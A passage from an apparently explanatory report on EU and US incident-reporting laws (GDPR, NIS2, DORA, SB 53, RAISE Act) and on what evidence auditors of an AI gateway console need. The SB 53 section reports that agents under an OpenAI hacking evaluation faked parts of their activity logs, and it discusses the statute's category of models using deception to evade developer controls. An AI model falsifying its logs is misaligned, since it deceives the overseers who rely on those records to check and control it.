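- The GDPR applies to nearly everyone who handles personal data in the EU, and so to most operators that store prompts. An operator working on a client's behalf must tell the client about a breach without undue delay, and must let the client audit how it handles the data.
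- NIS2 applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors. These include cloud providers and managed service providers, so a large enough contractor that runs gateways for clients would normally fall under it. It requires measures such as access control and supply-chain security.
- DORA applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms. It reaches most vendors through their contracts, which must give the client rights to inspect and audit any service that supports an important function. European supervisors directly oversee only the suppliers they have designated as critical.

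The AI Act separately requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code sets fixed deadlines for these reports, giving signatories five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights, and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | First report | Later reports |
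|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The client, to its data protection authority | 72 hours after learning of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | Missing details as they emerge; a notice to the people affected if their risk is high |
| NIS2 | The covered operator, to the national cybersecurity authority or response team | 24 hours after learning of a significant incident | A fuller notice at 72 hours and a final report a month later |
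| DORA | The financial client, to its supervisor | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | An update 72 hours after the first report and a final report a month after the update |
| EU Code | The developer, to the AI Office | 5 days after learning of its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach | Updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it |

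Suppose an operator covered by NIS2 confirms at 9 a.m. on Monday that an intruder has copied records from a hospital and a bank, and warns both at 11 a.m. The operator's own early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. If the bank classifies the incident as major at 3 p.m. on Monday, its first report is due by 7 p.m. that day. The hospital has until 11 a.m. on Thursday to report.

If the operator had waited until Thursday to warn the hospital, the hospital would still have had 72 hours from then, but the operator would probably have broken its duty to warn its client without undue delay. Sending an incomplete notice promptly is better than waiting until it is complete.

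### Why the Hugging Face incident didn't trigger SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if somebody is in imminent danger of death or injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Violations can cost a large developer up to $1 million each, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

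The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarises as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
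- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. According to KQED, the incident fell short because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Goyal and colleagues give essentially the same explanation.

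The evaluation exclusion is narrower than these accounts suggest. In the statute, it applies only to the deception category, and only to evaluations designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, and Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI therefore arguably should have reported the incident as deception. The state would still have to show that the incident demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is harder.

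Under SB 53's injury requirement, a developer wouldn't have to report the theft of model weights from an evaluator's server unless someone was hurt. An evaluator's contract should therefore require prompt notice of any unauthorised access, whether or not the law does.

SB 53 doesn't require outside audits either. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a large developer that uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risk must describe their involvement in its transparency report. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

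The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Office of Emergency Services, starting on 1 January 2027, to send the Legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The first report may be short because the threshold for incidents is so high.

### Other American rules

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it relies on published safety plans and incident reports, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. A developer covered by both laws should plan for the shorter deadline.

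Two other California bills concern auditors more directly. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. Legislators often rewrite bills heavily, so auditors should check the current text and status of AB 1405, SB 813 and Illinois' SB 315 before relying on them.

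The federal FRONTIER Act is only a proposal. Goyal and colleagues noted in November 2026 that some federal legislation would require audits of frontier companies, but a proposal gives evaluators no right of access. The White House accord of September 2026 isn't binding, so evaluators can't use it to compel access. A large customer could make the accord's promises enforceable by writing them into a purchasing contract.

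### An auditor's evidence list for a console

Whatever law applies, an auditor needs evidence that the console works as its operator claims. A written policy shows only what the operator intended. These are the main items to request, with a test for each:

| Evidence | Test |
|---|---|
| List of outside accounts, owners and end dates | Export the accounts directly from the login service and look for any missing from the list |
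| Approvals for privileged access | Choose 60 sessions at random from the log and find the approval for each |
| Separation between tenants | Use one test tenant's account to request another test tenant's record; the console should refuse and log the attempt |
| Proof that old access has ended | Have former users' accounts and keys tried under supervision; all should fail |
| Log of privileged actions | Have an administrator read a test record, then try to delete the log entry; the tenant's copy should still show the reading |
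| List of suppliers that can reach the console | Compare it with invoices and with the outside addresses in the network records |
| Approved software versions | Calculate the running software's hash and compare it with the approved one |
| Retention and deletion settings | Search live storage and backups for a test record that should have expired |
| Backups | Restore one on a spare machine and open a test tenant's records |
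| Incident reports and exercise results | Compare the times in the log with the legal deadlines |

The auditor should choose the samples, because an operator would tend to pick its tidiest records. If all 60 sampled sessions have an approval, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all sessions lack one. With 10,000 sessions a month, nearly 500 could still lack approval. For the most dangerous powers, such as exporting a whole archive, the auditor should check every session.

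The auditor's own access also needs limits. Most of these tests can use test tenants, so the auditor rarely needs to read real conversations. The operator should list the auditor's account in the inventory and close the account when the audit ends.

### What a security certificate shows

Vendors often answer such requests with a general security certificate. A SOC 2 Type II report covers how well controls worked over a period, usually several months, unlike the Type I report that METR holds. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that an organisation has a system for managing its security risks.

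Certificates and SOC 2 reports are useful evidence that an outsider has examined the organisation, but each covers only a stated scope. A certificate for a vendor's hosted gateway doesn't cover a copy the client runs on its own servers. A SOC 2 report can leave out the vendor's suppliers, or assume that clients have protected their own administrator accounts. A client should ask for the full report and read the scope, dates, assumptions and any failed tests.

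Even a faultless certificate doesn't show how much damage a compromised vendor could cause. Two vendors could have identical certificates even if one's administrators can read a single tenant's prompts and the other's can read those of 200 tenants. The certificate also may not show whether the vendor's support staff can turn on prompt storage, or whether a stolen provider key has a spending limit, so the evidence list has to cover all of these points.

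### How much confidence an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to express how much confidence an audit of a developer deserves. AAL-1, which they recommend as a starting point for frontier AI generally, corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors at that level still rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system.

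At AAL-2, auditors get more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the leading developers, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

These levels are easy to confuse with Charnock's AL1 to AL3, which measure access. An evaluator might have full white-box access to a model and still give only modest assurance, for instance if the company chose the model version and nobody checked that customers got the same one.

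Several of the people who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR and Apollo, and would benefit from more demand for audits. But the paper also proposes that auditors disclose financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when moving between audit work and industry, which would make audits harder to oversell.

They also want every finding to list the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse when those conditions change. Console auditors could adopt this now. If an auditor confirms that no administrator can read prompts without approval, the report should say that the finding lapses once the operator replaces its login service or adds an administrator role.
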